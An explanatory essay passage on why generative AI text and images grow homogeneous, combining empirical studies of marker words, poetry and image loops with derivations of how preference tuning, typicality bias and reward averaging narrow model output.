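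$$q=(1-\beta)\,p_{\text{human}}+\beta\,p_{\text{model}}$$

where *p* is the chance that a text of each kind contains the word. Nobody knows *p* for model-assisted texts, but it can't be more than 1, and so

$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{q-p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}$$

In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with the 33% expected from the trend before ChatGPT. The excess is 17 percentage points, but the formula puts the share of assisted abstracts at 25% or more, because some of them would have contained the word anyway. When the researchers used groups of words large enough that almost every assisted text would contain at least one, this minimum came close to the true share. By this method, 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 showed signs of a model's help.

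That figure counts a paper if a model helped with any part of it. For random passages of 255 words, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. The method also assumes that human vocabulary would have kept to its old trend. The estimate may be too high if people have picked up the models' words, or too low if they avoid them on purpose.

A count of assisted papers also doesn't measure how alike the papers are. Holzwarth and colleagues come closest to measuring that when they compare countries. Before 2023, authors in countries where most people aren't native English speakers used the marker words much less than authors in English-speaking countries. By 2025, the two groups used them almost equally often. Much of that convergence may be welcome, since it includes people writing more fluently in a foreign language.

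### A million poems

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (October 2026), Matthews and Hamilton produced the largest collection of generated poetry so far. They had 16 models write 1.13 million poems on 248 subjects in 15 forms, such as the haiku and the sonnet. Using the same prompt wording throughout might have caused some of the repetition in the poems, so they used 70,680 different prompts, also written by language models.

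Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, opened 17% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Given the same request for a haiku about incarceration, one model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and a model from another developer began with "Cold steel walls confine".

Human poets like the word "light" too, and Matthews and Hamilton don't report how often it appears in human poems. They do compare how heavily models and people rely on their favourite words and rhymes, using 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation, an American literary organisation. The most frequent 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all the rhymes in a model's poems, compared with 12% in the human poems. The most frequent 1% of words made up 46% to 62% of all the words in a model's poems, compared with 25% in the human poems.

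This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger collection contains more rare words, so 1% of its vocabulary is a longer list that covers more of the text. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model would be fairer. The human poems had also passed through editors, who tend to reject stock phrases.

The models could have written more varied poems. Even the weakest model used nearly 3,800 different words in rhymes, but most of its rhymes drew on a small fraction of them. The most common rhyme words also differed between companies. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Google's Gemma models, depending on the version, and in no more than 2% of any other model's poems.

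### Pictures in a closed loop

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) looked for sameness in pictures by connecting two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a sentence, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. They started from 100 deliberately varied sentences and ran each one at seven levels of randomness in the descriptions, for a total of 700 runs of 100 cycles each.

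One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, passed through a library and ended in a luxurious red room. The researchers sorted the 700 final descriptions by similarity and found 12 motifs they call "visual elevator music", including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors.

The figure of 12 is only a rough count of the kinds of picture. When the researchers sorted the runs at each level of randomness separately, they mostly found between 15 and 20 groups. All 700 runs together must contain at least as many kinds of picture as any subset of them, so the 12 groups must be broader. One of them, "sports and action imagery", could include many different pictures.

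Hintze and colleagues think the motifs come from the training data, which may contain too many stock photographs and tourist pictures. As Hintze says in Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, "the common denominator in those images is what we take pictures of." This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models on different pictures. Other parts of the set-up could also have narrowed the results. They left guidance, which reduces variety, at its default strength, and a 50-word description has little room for unusual details. When they tried four generators with four describers, the runs again ended in generic pictures. The choice of describer affected the size of the changes between steps far more than the choice of generator did.

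Some drift was inevitable. People who retell a story in a chain also pull it towards what they already expect, and a loop that loses a little information at each step will eventually lose the original content. The loop also compounds small biases. If each cycle removed only 3% of whatever was unusual in a picture, nobody would notice the loss in a single step, but less than 5% would be left after 100 cycles. Most people generate pictures without any such loop, and they now use much newer generators. The experiment shows the direction of these older models' bias, but not how generic an ordinary generated picture is.

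### People who write with AI

People's work can also become more alike when they take ideas from the same model. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an online experiment in which some writers of short stories had access to ideas from a language model. Readers found the assisted stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But the assisted stories were more similar to one another than the unassisted stories were.

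Later experiments have mostly agreed. In the earlier experiment, similarity scores rose by 10.7% for writers who could get one idea and 8.9% for those who could get five. A Chinese-language replication in *Epitome* (2025) found rises of 9% to 11%. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that AI help lowered diversity by 0.86 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.40 to 1.33. Leaving out one extreme result reduces the estimate to 0.66. The evidence that AI help lowers diversity is fairly strong, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

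Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, did not find the loss of variety, and their experiment suggests its cause. The ideas given to the original writers all came from the same prompt. When Wan and Kalman ran such a prompt 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 0.91. When they had a model write plots as ten invented people, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean, the similarity between different people's plots fell to 0.83. Writers who received these plots produced stories no more alike than those of writers without help.

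AI-assisted stories seem to converge because everyone gets similar suggestions. Outside the laboratory, people write their own prompts, which should make the stories more varied, but few will first invent someone like Carlos.

The amount of human work also affects how similar outputs are. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), most participants with AI help began from very similar drafts, which grew steadily more varied as people edited them. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether the stage at which a person steps in matters.

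A model can also change the style of a text whose ideas are entirely the author's. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models had half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives compared with essays people wrote alone. Even when the models made only minimal edits, they removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns. When people revised essays, they usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Along with the pronouns, the models' versions lost much of the first-person experience that distinguishes one person's essay from another's.

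### How repetition could make a single item feel false

These measurements don't record how anyone feels about a single text or picture. To explain why repetition would make one feel false, we have to assume that people learn how often certain features occur in generated work and react when they see them again.

"Tapestry" shows how strong such a clue could be. It appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's passages, and at 155 times the human rate, so roughly 0.15% of human passages should contain it. Suppose that a reader has absorbed these frequencies and expects one passage in ten to be generated. After seeing the word, they should put the chance at

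$$\frac{0.1\times0.23}{0.1\times0.23+0.9\times0.0015}\approx 94\%$$

Less conspicuous clues can also add up. If a text shows five independent habits, each twice as common in generated text as in human writing, the odds that it was generated rise 32-fold. A reader might feel sure that it was generated but be unable to say why, because no single habit would be suspicious.

A teacher marking 30 essays on one question may see the same ideas repeated, as in the *Artificial Hivemind* tests. Most people, however, see answers to different requests, and these mainly share a style. Embedding scores barely reflect this shared style. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different requests had a similarity of 0.111 if they came from the same model and 0.109 if they came from different ones. Counts of words, grammar and opening phrases are therefore better evidence of what an ordinary reader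 could learn to notice than embedding scores are.

Recognising a work as generated could then make it feel false, since people rate a story lower, and as slightly eerier, when they believe an AI wrote it. Some evidence supports each step, but few studies directly test whether seeing many outputs makes a new, faultless one feel false, so the link is still an inference. People might also just be bored by what they have seen before.

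Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to read 50 texts by one model or 50 by human authors, without mentioning AI. Both groups would then rate new, carefully checked texts by that model for eeriness and artificiality. If repetition is responsible, the people who had read the model's texts should give higher ratings. If the prose is too typical, the people who had read human authors should find the new texts just as artificial.

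## The mathematics of why preference training narrows output

The training objectives set out at the start are simple enough to solve on paper, and the solutions show how varied a model's output would be if training worked perfectly. They can help explain why models so often compare time to a river, which counting the comparisons can't do. Unless a source is named, the numbers in the examples below are invented to illustrate the size of an effect.

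### The most probable item is not a typical one

It is tempting to think that a generator would look most natural if it always produced its most probable output. The bell curve shows why it wouldn't. Draw 10,000 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and treat them as the coordinates of one point *x*. The probability density of that point is

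$$p(x)=(2\pi)^{-5000}\,e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2/2}$$

The density is highest at the centre, where every coordinate is zero. A sample's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 10,000, and the distance is about 100. The standard deviation of the distance is only 0.7, so practically every sample lies between 97 and 103 units from the centre. The density at the centre is *e*⁵⁰⁰⁰ times as high as at a typical sample, but nobody will ever draw a point near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume compared with the region about 100 units away.

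The centre is also the average of all the samples, and the same geometry explains the clue that the super-recognisers used to spot generated faces.

Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, makes the same point with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 300 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 510 heads. Anyone who saw 1,000 heads would still suspect a fault, because so many sequences have roughly 510 heads that one of them is almost certain to come up instead.

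Suppose that a writer's next word is the most likely one 60% of the time. A normal 100-word passage would then contain about 40 less likely words, and the chance of it containing none is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10²². A program that always took the most likely word would produce none, though no single choice would look wrong. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared machine text with human text on probability, variety and repetition, and concluded that maximising probability is the wrong way to generate open-ended text.

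"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" found that the models of the time gave unreliable probabilities for unlikely words, so sampling from the full distribution produced nonsense. It proposed sampling only from the smallest group of words that holds most of the probability. This removes the nonsense, but also some of the odd words that a person would have used.

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that finds pictures to which an image generator assigns a higher likelihood than to its usual output. Many of these pictures were blurry or looked like cartoons, even when the training data contained no such pictures. The experiment shows that a model can assign a higher likelihood to a less realistic picture than to a photograph. It doesn't explain the look of everyday generated pictures, because ordinary samplers don't search for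 the most likely ones.

### A test for realism

Keeping away from the peak isn't enough to make something realistic. A list of 10,000 ones also lies exactly 100 units from the centre, but nobody would take it for random numbers. Theis proposes a test that compares an item's improbability with the length of its shortest description:

$$U(x)=-\log_2 P(x)-K(x)$$

Here *P* is the distribution of real items, and *K*(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints *x*. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the first term is 1,000 whatever the result. No program much shorter than 1,000 bits can print an ordinary sequence, so *U* is near zero. A program that prints 1,000 heads might be only 50 bits long, so *U* is about 950 and the sequence counts as unrealistic.

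A sequence can also fail by being too even. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025), the longest run in a sequence that passes every such test must be close to a particular length, which is about ten for heads in 1,000 fair tosses. If someone fakes 1,000 tosses and never writes more than four heads in a row, the list is recognisably fake even though no single toss is an error, because fewer than one fair sequence in ten million is that even. The viewers who complained that a clip looked "too perfect" may have noticed something similar, although a coin sequence is very different from a video.

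No computer can calculate *K* exactly, so the test is an ideal. Theis extends it to several outputs at once, on the grounds that people also see many and remember some of them. If a generator *Q* produces *B* outputs, the average score per output is at least

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)-\frac{1}{B}\log_2\frac{1}{\pi_Q}$$

The first term measures how much the generator's output differs from the real thing, in bits per output. The second is the number of bits needed to describe the generator's habits, divided by the number of outputs seen. If the difference is 20 bits per output and the habits take 1,000 bits to describe, the formula guarantees no positive score for the first 50 outputs. After that, the guaranteed score rises with each output.

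This fits the house-style explanation, but Theis's ideal observer would detect far more than a person could, so a generator that failed the test might still fool everyone.

### What guidance aims at

Guidance, the setting that amplifies a caption's effect on a picture, implicitly aims at a distribution that *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes:

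$$p_\gamma(x\mid c)\ \propto\ p(x\mid c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}$$

A γ of 1 means no guidance, and higher values make the guidance stronger. Suppose the brightness of all pictures averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2, while the brightness of sunny beach pictures averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1. With γ at 5, the formula gives beach pictures whose brightness averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. They are brighter on average than real beach pictures, and their brightness varies half as much.

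Guidance favours images that are more probable with the caption than without it, rather than simply the most probable image, which is why Theis sees it as a crude version of the realism test. With a beach caption, it strongly favours brightness, which is more typical of beach pictures than of pictures in general. It doesn't favour a blank grey image, which is no more typical of beaches than of anything else.

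Actual generators follow this formula only loosely. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* cites proofs that two common sampling methods give different results, and that neither matches the formula. *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) found that some distortions seen in low-dimensional examples like the beaches disappear as the number of dimensions grows. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that most of the theory covers captions whose pictures form a single cluster, so it can't explain how guidance loses whole kinds of picture.

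### The optimum under a KL penalty

Preference tuning adds a reward. For one prompt, the objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

The reward part takes no account of variety, so any protection for it has to come from the penalty.

To find the best possible π, define a new distribution *q* by multiplying the starting probabilities by an exponential of the reward, with *Z* chosen so that the total is 1:

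$$q(y)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Rearranging this gives *r*(*y*) = β log(*q*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. If we put that into the objective, π_ref cancels out and leaves

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,q)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals *q*, so *q* is the optimum. *DreOPD* (2026) gives this proof for bounded rewards, and *GARDO* (2025) applies the formula to image generators.

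Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes *Z*:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two conclusions from this ratio. The first concerns small differences in reward. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and one scores 0.1 higher, the outcome depends heavily on β:

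| β | Odds in favour of the better answer | Its share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | practically 100% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that raters chose the better answer 52.5% of the time. With β at 1, the trained model would reproduce this nearly even split. With β at 0.02, it would give the better answer almost every time. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for β. However, the effect of any given β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β.

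They also conclude that answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, whatever the value of β. If a base model compares time to a river 30 times as often as to a thief, and raters like both equally, the optimum will still have that 30-to-1 ratio. Preference tuning won't correct an imbalance that was already in the base model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty *prevents* mode collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. The algebra is right, but an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice. Collapse has a different meaning in the two papers, and the meaning relevant to someone reading a model's output is concentration on a few answers.

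Measuring the KL penalty in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one, doesn't solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then has a different form, with a number Λ set so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

For the same two answers and a β of 0.02, this gives a split of about 91% to 9%. That is less extreme than 99.3% to 0.7%, but still far from the raters' 52.5% to 47.5%. Tied answers also keep their starting ratio here.

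### How a rare habit can win

The ratio formula doesn't always favour what was common to begin with. Suppose that the starting model gives an ordinary answer 20 times as often as an unusual one, but the unusual one scores 0.3 higher. The two become equally probable when

$$\beta=\frac{0.3}{\ln 20}\approx0.10$$

The unusual answer becomes more probable than the ordinary one only when β is small enough. Preference training can therefore narrow a model's output toward text that is quite untypical of human writing.

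This could explain the overuse of words like "tapestry", which GPT-4o used 155 times as often as human writers did. If its base model used the word at the human rate, a reward advantage of β ln 155, or about 5β, would produce that increase. With β at 0.1, the advantage is 0.5, which would correspond to raters preferring passages with the word about 62% of the time. This calculation assumes the word is the only difference between two passages, and other stages of training could have had the same effect. Still, a mild preference for a rare word would be enough, even if no rater wanted it in a quarter of all passages.

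Raters may also like something for a bad reason. *GARDO* notes that if the reward model ranks two pictures in the wrong order, training will make the worse one more likely. The exponential magnifies this error just as it magnifies a real preference.

### Ties that training breaks

GX-Chen and colleagues also got a result that their formula doesn't fully explain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, in all but one run, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. According to the formula, the two answers should have kept their starting ratio. Training therefore narrowed the model's output more than the objective required, unless the model hardly ever wrote 2 to begin with.

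Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that concerns the path of training and not its end point. They consider a model that maximises average reward alone, with no penalty, by taking very small steps uphill. Let *aᵢ* be the amount by which the reward for answer *i* exceeds the current average. Then the odds between any two answers change at the rate

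$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

The model learns from the answers it samples, so an answer that comes up more often is reinforced more strongly. If two good answers have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a bad answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 20%, the average reward is 0.8. Both good answers are 0.2 above that average. Multiplying this margin by each answer's probability gives an update of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the first and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the second, so the first pulls further ahead even though both have the same reward.

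Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable. In this example it is also slow, because the pressure that drives it depends on there being a worse answer. Solving the equations gives about 78% and 21% for the good answers when the bad one has fallen to 1%. Reaching 96.5% and 3.5% would take about 80 times as long. If all the answers were equally good, the percentages would change only by chance.

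The theorem also requires that each final answer have a fixed reward, that the model adjust a separate score for each answer, and that every step follow the exact slope. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, although Sinha and colleagues write that the penalty makes no difference as long as the objective is still average reward. The penalty pulls the model back toward its starting point, and this pull balances the reward at the optimum derived above, where answers with equal reward keep their original ratio. The theorem therefore describes training in which the penalty is absent or too weak to matter.

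Another test of the idea used a small grid world with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. If every route were equally likely at first, the second goal would get a sixth of the visits. A standard algorithm with a bonus for randomness ended up at the first goal nearly every time, even though it had found both early in training.

Ideas in prose are like the goals, and the possible wordings of each idea are like the routes to it. There may be more natural ways to say that time flows like a river than that it steals like a thief. If so, the river metaphor would receive more of the training signal even if readers liked both equally. Nobody seems to have tested this with metaphors.

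### A taste for the familiar

Typicality bias would also break ties between equally good answers. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before and what is easy to take in. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the base model's own log probability to measure how familiar a text is:

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

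The first term is the answer's true quality, and α sets the strength of the bias. With α at 0.5, halving an answer's base probability lowers its score by about 0.35 points. Raters would then choose the more familiar of two equally good answers 59% of the time if it was twice as probable as the other.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

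The base probabilities are now raised to a power greater than 1. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the power is 6. Three equally good answers that the base model gives 50%, 30% and 20% of the time would change as follows:

| Base probability | Sixth power | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.015625 | 95.2% |
| 30% | 0.000729 | 4.4% |
| 20% | 0.000064 | 0.4% |

The effective number of answers, the measure of variety used earlier, falls from 2.8 to 1.2. These values of α and β are only illustrative. For the rarest answer to become as likely as the most common one, its true quality would have to be 0.55 points higher, enough to win 63% of comparisons among raters with no typicality bias.

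A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the bias is in the choices it learns from. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that a larger sample of the same choices wouldn't help either. "Bias" may not be the right word, though. If people enjoy familiar phrasing, familiarity is part of what makes an answer good for them, and the same algebra describes a model optimized too narrowly for that taste.

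There is a gap between the formula and the evidence for it. The formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, but when *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from ratings, it uses the average log probability per token. If raters respond to that average, then for answers of *n* tokens the power is

$$1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta n}$$

For answers of 100 tokens, the same α and β give a power of 1.05 instead of 6. The probabilities of the three answers would barely change, to about 51%, 30% and 19%. Raters' liking for familiar text could therefore be real but too weak to cause much collapse in long answers. The effect would be stronger in short ones, such as jokes or slogans.

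Even a small power can matter when an output has many parts, though. Raising the density of the 10,000-dimensional bell curve to the power γ gives another bell curve whose samples lie about 100/√γ from the centre. That distance is 41 at a power of 6 and 95 at a power of 1.1. Practically all the original samples lie more than 97 from the centre, so an observer who could measure the distance would recognise almost every sharpened sample without comparing it with others. Text and pictures aren't bell curves, and no one has shown that people can sense such a distance, but the example shows how excess typicality could make a single item recognisable.

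### Averaging different tastes

So far the raters have agreed apart from noise. When they disagree, the reward model has to combine their tastes in a single score. Suppose that 60% of raters always prefer plain prose and 40% always prefer ornate prose. The Bradley–Terry gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that writes both equally often, the trained model would write plain prose 98% of the time. Two readers in five would get their preferred style in only one answer out of 59.

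The winner need not be anyone's favourite. Suppose that three equally large groups of raters love three different styles, A, B and C, and that every group ranks a fourth style, D, second. When D meets A, only the group that loves A votes against it, so D wins two thirds of the comparisons, and the same goes for B and C. If each group is indifferent between the two styles it likes least, A, B and C tie with one another. The Bradley–Terry scores that fit these results exactly put D above the rest by

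$$\ln\frac{2/3}{1/3}=\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

If the starting model uses all four styles equally often and β is 0.1, D's weight at the optimum is *e* to the power 6.9, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024, against 1 for each of the others. Its share of the output is

$$\frac{1024}{1024+3}\approx 99.7\%$$

Every rater has a style they prefer to D, and they will hardly ever see it.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the general problem of what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that in this setting scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. D wins two thirds of its comparisons with the other styles, while A, B and C each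 win four ninths of theirs. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two outputs, and a reward model that can give each output any score.

Serving everyone D could be a good compromise or a poor one. If people value their favourite at 10, their second choice at 6 and the rest at 0, always giving them D is worth 6 on average, while choosing A, B or C at random is worth only 3.3. If they value their second choice at 1 instead, D is worth only 1 and the random choice is still worth 3.3. But the comparisons are the same in both cases, because raters say only which of two outputs they prefer, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from such comparisons, however many it has.

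In their example, a company trains a chatbot on feedback from college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and don't want to read about grants for low-income students. If 80% of users prefer answers that leave out the grants, the reward gap between the two kinds of answer is ln 4. With β at 0.1 and both kinds equally likely before training, the trained chatbot would mention the grants in about one answer in a million, even though the information matters far more to the 20% than leaving it out matters to the rest.

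Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking does match the average values if the hidden influences act like random noise of the same kind on every output, so a rater's passing mood distorts the ranking less than a lasting difference in taste.

The context is also no longer hidden if it is clear from the prompt. A reward model can learn to score ornate prose higher when the user has asked for it, so averaging should narrow the output most when the prompt contains little information about what the user wants, as in "Write a metaphor about time."

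### What the proofs assume and leave out

Except for Sinha and colleagues' theorem, these results describe an optimum that real training usually stops short of. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a reward model on ordinary users' requests. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and to 3.88 with another, both well within the margin of error. An embedding score for variety of meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19, while variety of wording rose. These changes are far smaller than the near-total collapse in the table above. The model that learned to write 1 or 2, by contrast, narrowed more than it would have at the optimum. The formulas therefore predict the direction of the pressure better than they predict how varied a trained model's output will be.

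The proofs also assume that the reward stays fixed. In practice, developers can collect new comparisons from the latest model and retrain the reward model on them, and raters who have read a hundred river answers may start to prefer the thief answer. The algebra would also change if the reward depended on the model's other outputs or were rescaled to favour rare good answers. An outsider can't work out how strong the effects are in a commercial model without knowing its β and the scale of its rewards, and both may have varied across several rounds of training.

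The equations contain only probabilities and scores. They can explain why a model keeps returning to a few answers, including answers that nobody loves, but not why viewers find the output eerie. Explaining that requires a further claim about people, such as that they dislike what they have learned to recognise. Narrowness alone is not enough, since nobody finds it uncanny when a chatbot names Paris every time someone asks for the capital of France, even though its answers could not be narrower.

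## What preference data and reward models measure

The formulas for preference tuning take the reward as given, so we can't use them to determine whether people like what earns a high reward. Information about people's taste could be lost in three ways. People may choose outputs that they wouldn't stand by on reflection. The reward model may predict their choices incorrectly, which is the only one of the three problems that a more accurate reward model would fix. And people can't express a preference for variety by choosing between two outputs, because variety is a property of a set of outputs rather than of any one output.

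### Familiar answers in HelpSteer

Typicality bias, if it exists, lies in the raters' choices. Zhang and colleagues, who added it to the reward formula, looked for it in HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, supplied each answer's average log probability per token, $\bar\ell$, as a measure of how familiar it was. The researchers then fitted this formula to the ratings:

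$$P(i\text{ rated more helpful than }j)=\sigma\big(\alpha(\bar\ell_i-\bar\ell_j)\big)$$

If familiarity made no difference, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama's probabilities and 0.65 with GLM's, each with a standard error of 0.07, so the difference from zero is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect is moderate. When one answer was one standard deviation more familiar than the other, meaning its tokens were about 1.8 times as probable, raters found it more helpful about 59% of the time. The estimates were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49, when using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness.

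Zhang and colleagues also tested five smaller base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets, so the results from that dataset aren't direct evidence of what people prefer.

### Bias or clarity

A positive α shows that familiar answers tend to win, but not why. Clear sentences are usually easier to predict than muddled ones, so raters who cared only about clarity would also produce a positive α. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which generated text was worse when its likelihood was very high or very low. The formula assumes that extra familiarity always helps by the same amount, so it can't distinguish raters who avoided garbled answers from raters who avoided original ones.

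Length is another possible cause. A model can often predict the later words of a long answer more easily because it has more context, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people tend to choose longer answers. The regressions adjust only for correctness, so part of α could reflect a preference for longer answers.

Length also shows how hard it is to separate a bias from a real preference. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length more than doubled the models' failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. Some questions likewise need a familiar answer. A person who asks how to reset a router probably wants the usual instructions, but may want something less predictable in a poem. HelpSteer's raters were judging helpfulness, so their ratings are better evidence of what people want from instructions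 than of what they want from poetry.

Developers also use language models as judges, which could make the problem worse if each generation of judges favoured more predictable text than the last. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found little sign of this. Post-training made models' own writing more predictable but barely shifted their judgments toward predictable text.

### Quick choices and considered ones

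Preferring flattery is a clearer example of a choice that people might regret. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred. Few people, if asked, would say they prefer agreement to the truth.

Questions of taste have no factual answer, so researchers often treat expert judgements as the more considered ones. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier experiments in which average readers favoured AI writing and literary experts favoured human writing. But the experts always judged work by professional writers, while one of the two groups of average readers judged work by average writers. The experts and average readers may have disagreed partly because they read different texts.

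*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* avoids this problem by giving both groups excerpts from the same collection. Readers with MFA training strongly favoured the human excerpts for writing quality, while general readers leaned toward the AI ones. The MFA-trained readers had also written the human excerpts. They never judged their own, but they may have recognised and rewarded a style they shared.

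The experiment reveals only a little about why the experts disliked the AI writing. An AI detector's score strongly predicted their dislike, but the detector identified nearly all the texts correctly, so this result mostly restates their preference for human writing. Measured features of style, especially the density of clichés, accounted for only about 16% of the detector score's effect on their choices.

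Experts can also choose without reflecting, so a direct test of reflection would compare a person's quick choice with the same person's choice after careful thought. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) comes closer by telling writers that the text they had preferred in a blind comparison was AI-generated. Some then questioned their criteria for good writing, and many came to place its value in process and intention instead of aesthetic quality. They may have discovered what they cared about all along, or changed their standards to escape an unwelcome result. Either way, they changed their minds because they learned where the text came from, and a reward model never receives that information.

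Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) point out in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* that the usual question also requires raters to pick one of two outputs, even if they think both are bad. The recorded preference can therefore be the same for two bad poems as for two excellent ones.

### Learning from editors

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a reward model on professional editing instead. Their data came from 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with a professional writer's edited version. They treated the edited version as better and also used quality scores from 1 to 10 for both.

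They tested the result on five collections of judgements about writing, four by experts and one by visitors to LM Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each program's choice matched the human judgement. Skywork is a general-purpose reward model, and Pangram is an AI detector that was not trained to judge quality.

| Collection | Texts compared | Trained on edits | Skywork | Pangram |
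|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | AI and human | 99.8 | 90.3 | 100.0 |
| Art or Artifice | AI and human, or two by AI | 80.6 | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| LAMP | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Style Mimic | Two by humans | 67.3 | 34.0 | 47.3 |
| LM Arena | Two by AI, public votes | 51.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 60.5 | 65.0 |

Skywork's average of 60.5% is far below the 93% it scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Even that average is inflated, because a program can do well on Synthetic Mirror just by recognising AI text, as Pangram did. Without Synthetic Mirror, Skywork averages 53%, while the model trained on edits averages 68%. When humans wrote both texts, Skywork disagreed with the experts about two-thirds of the time.

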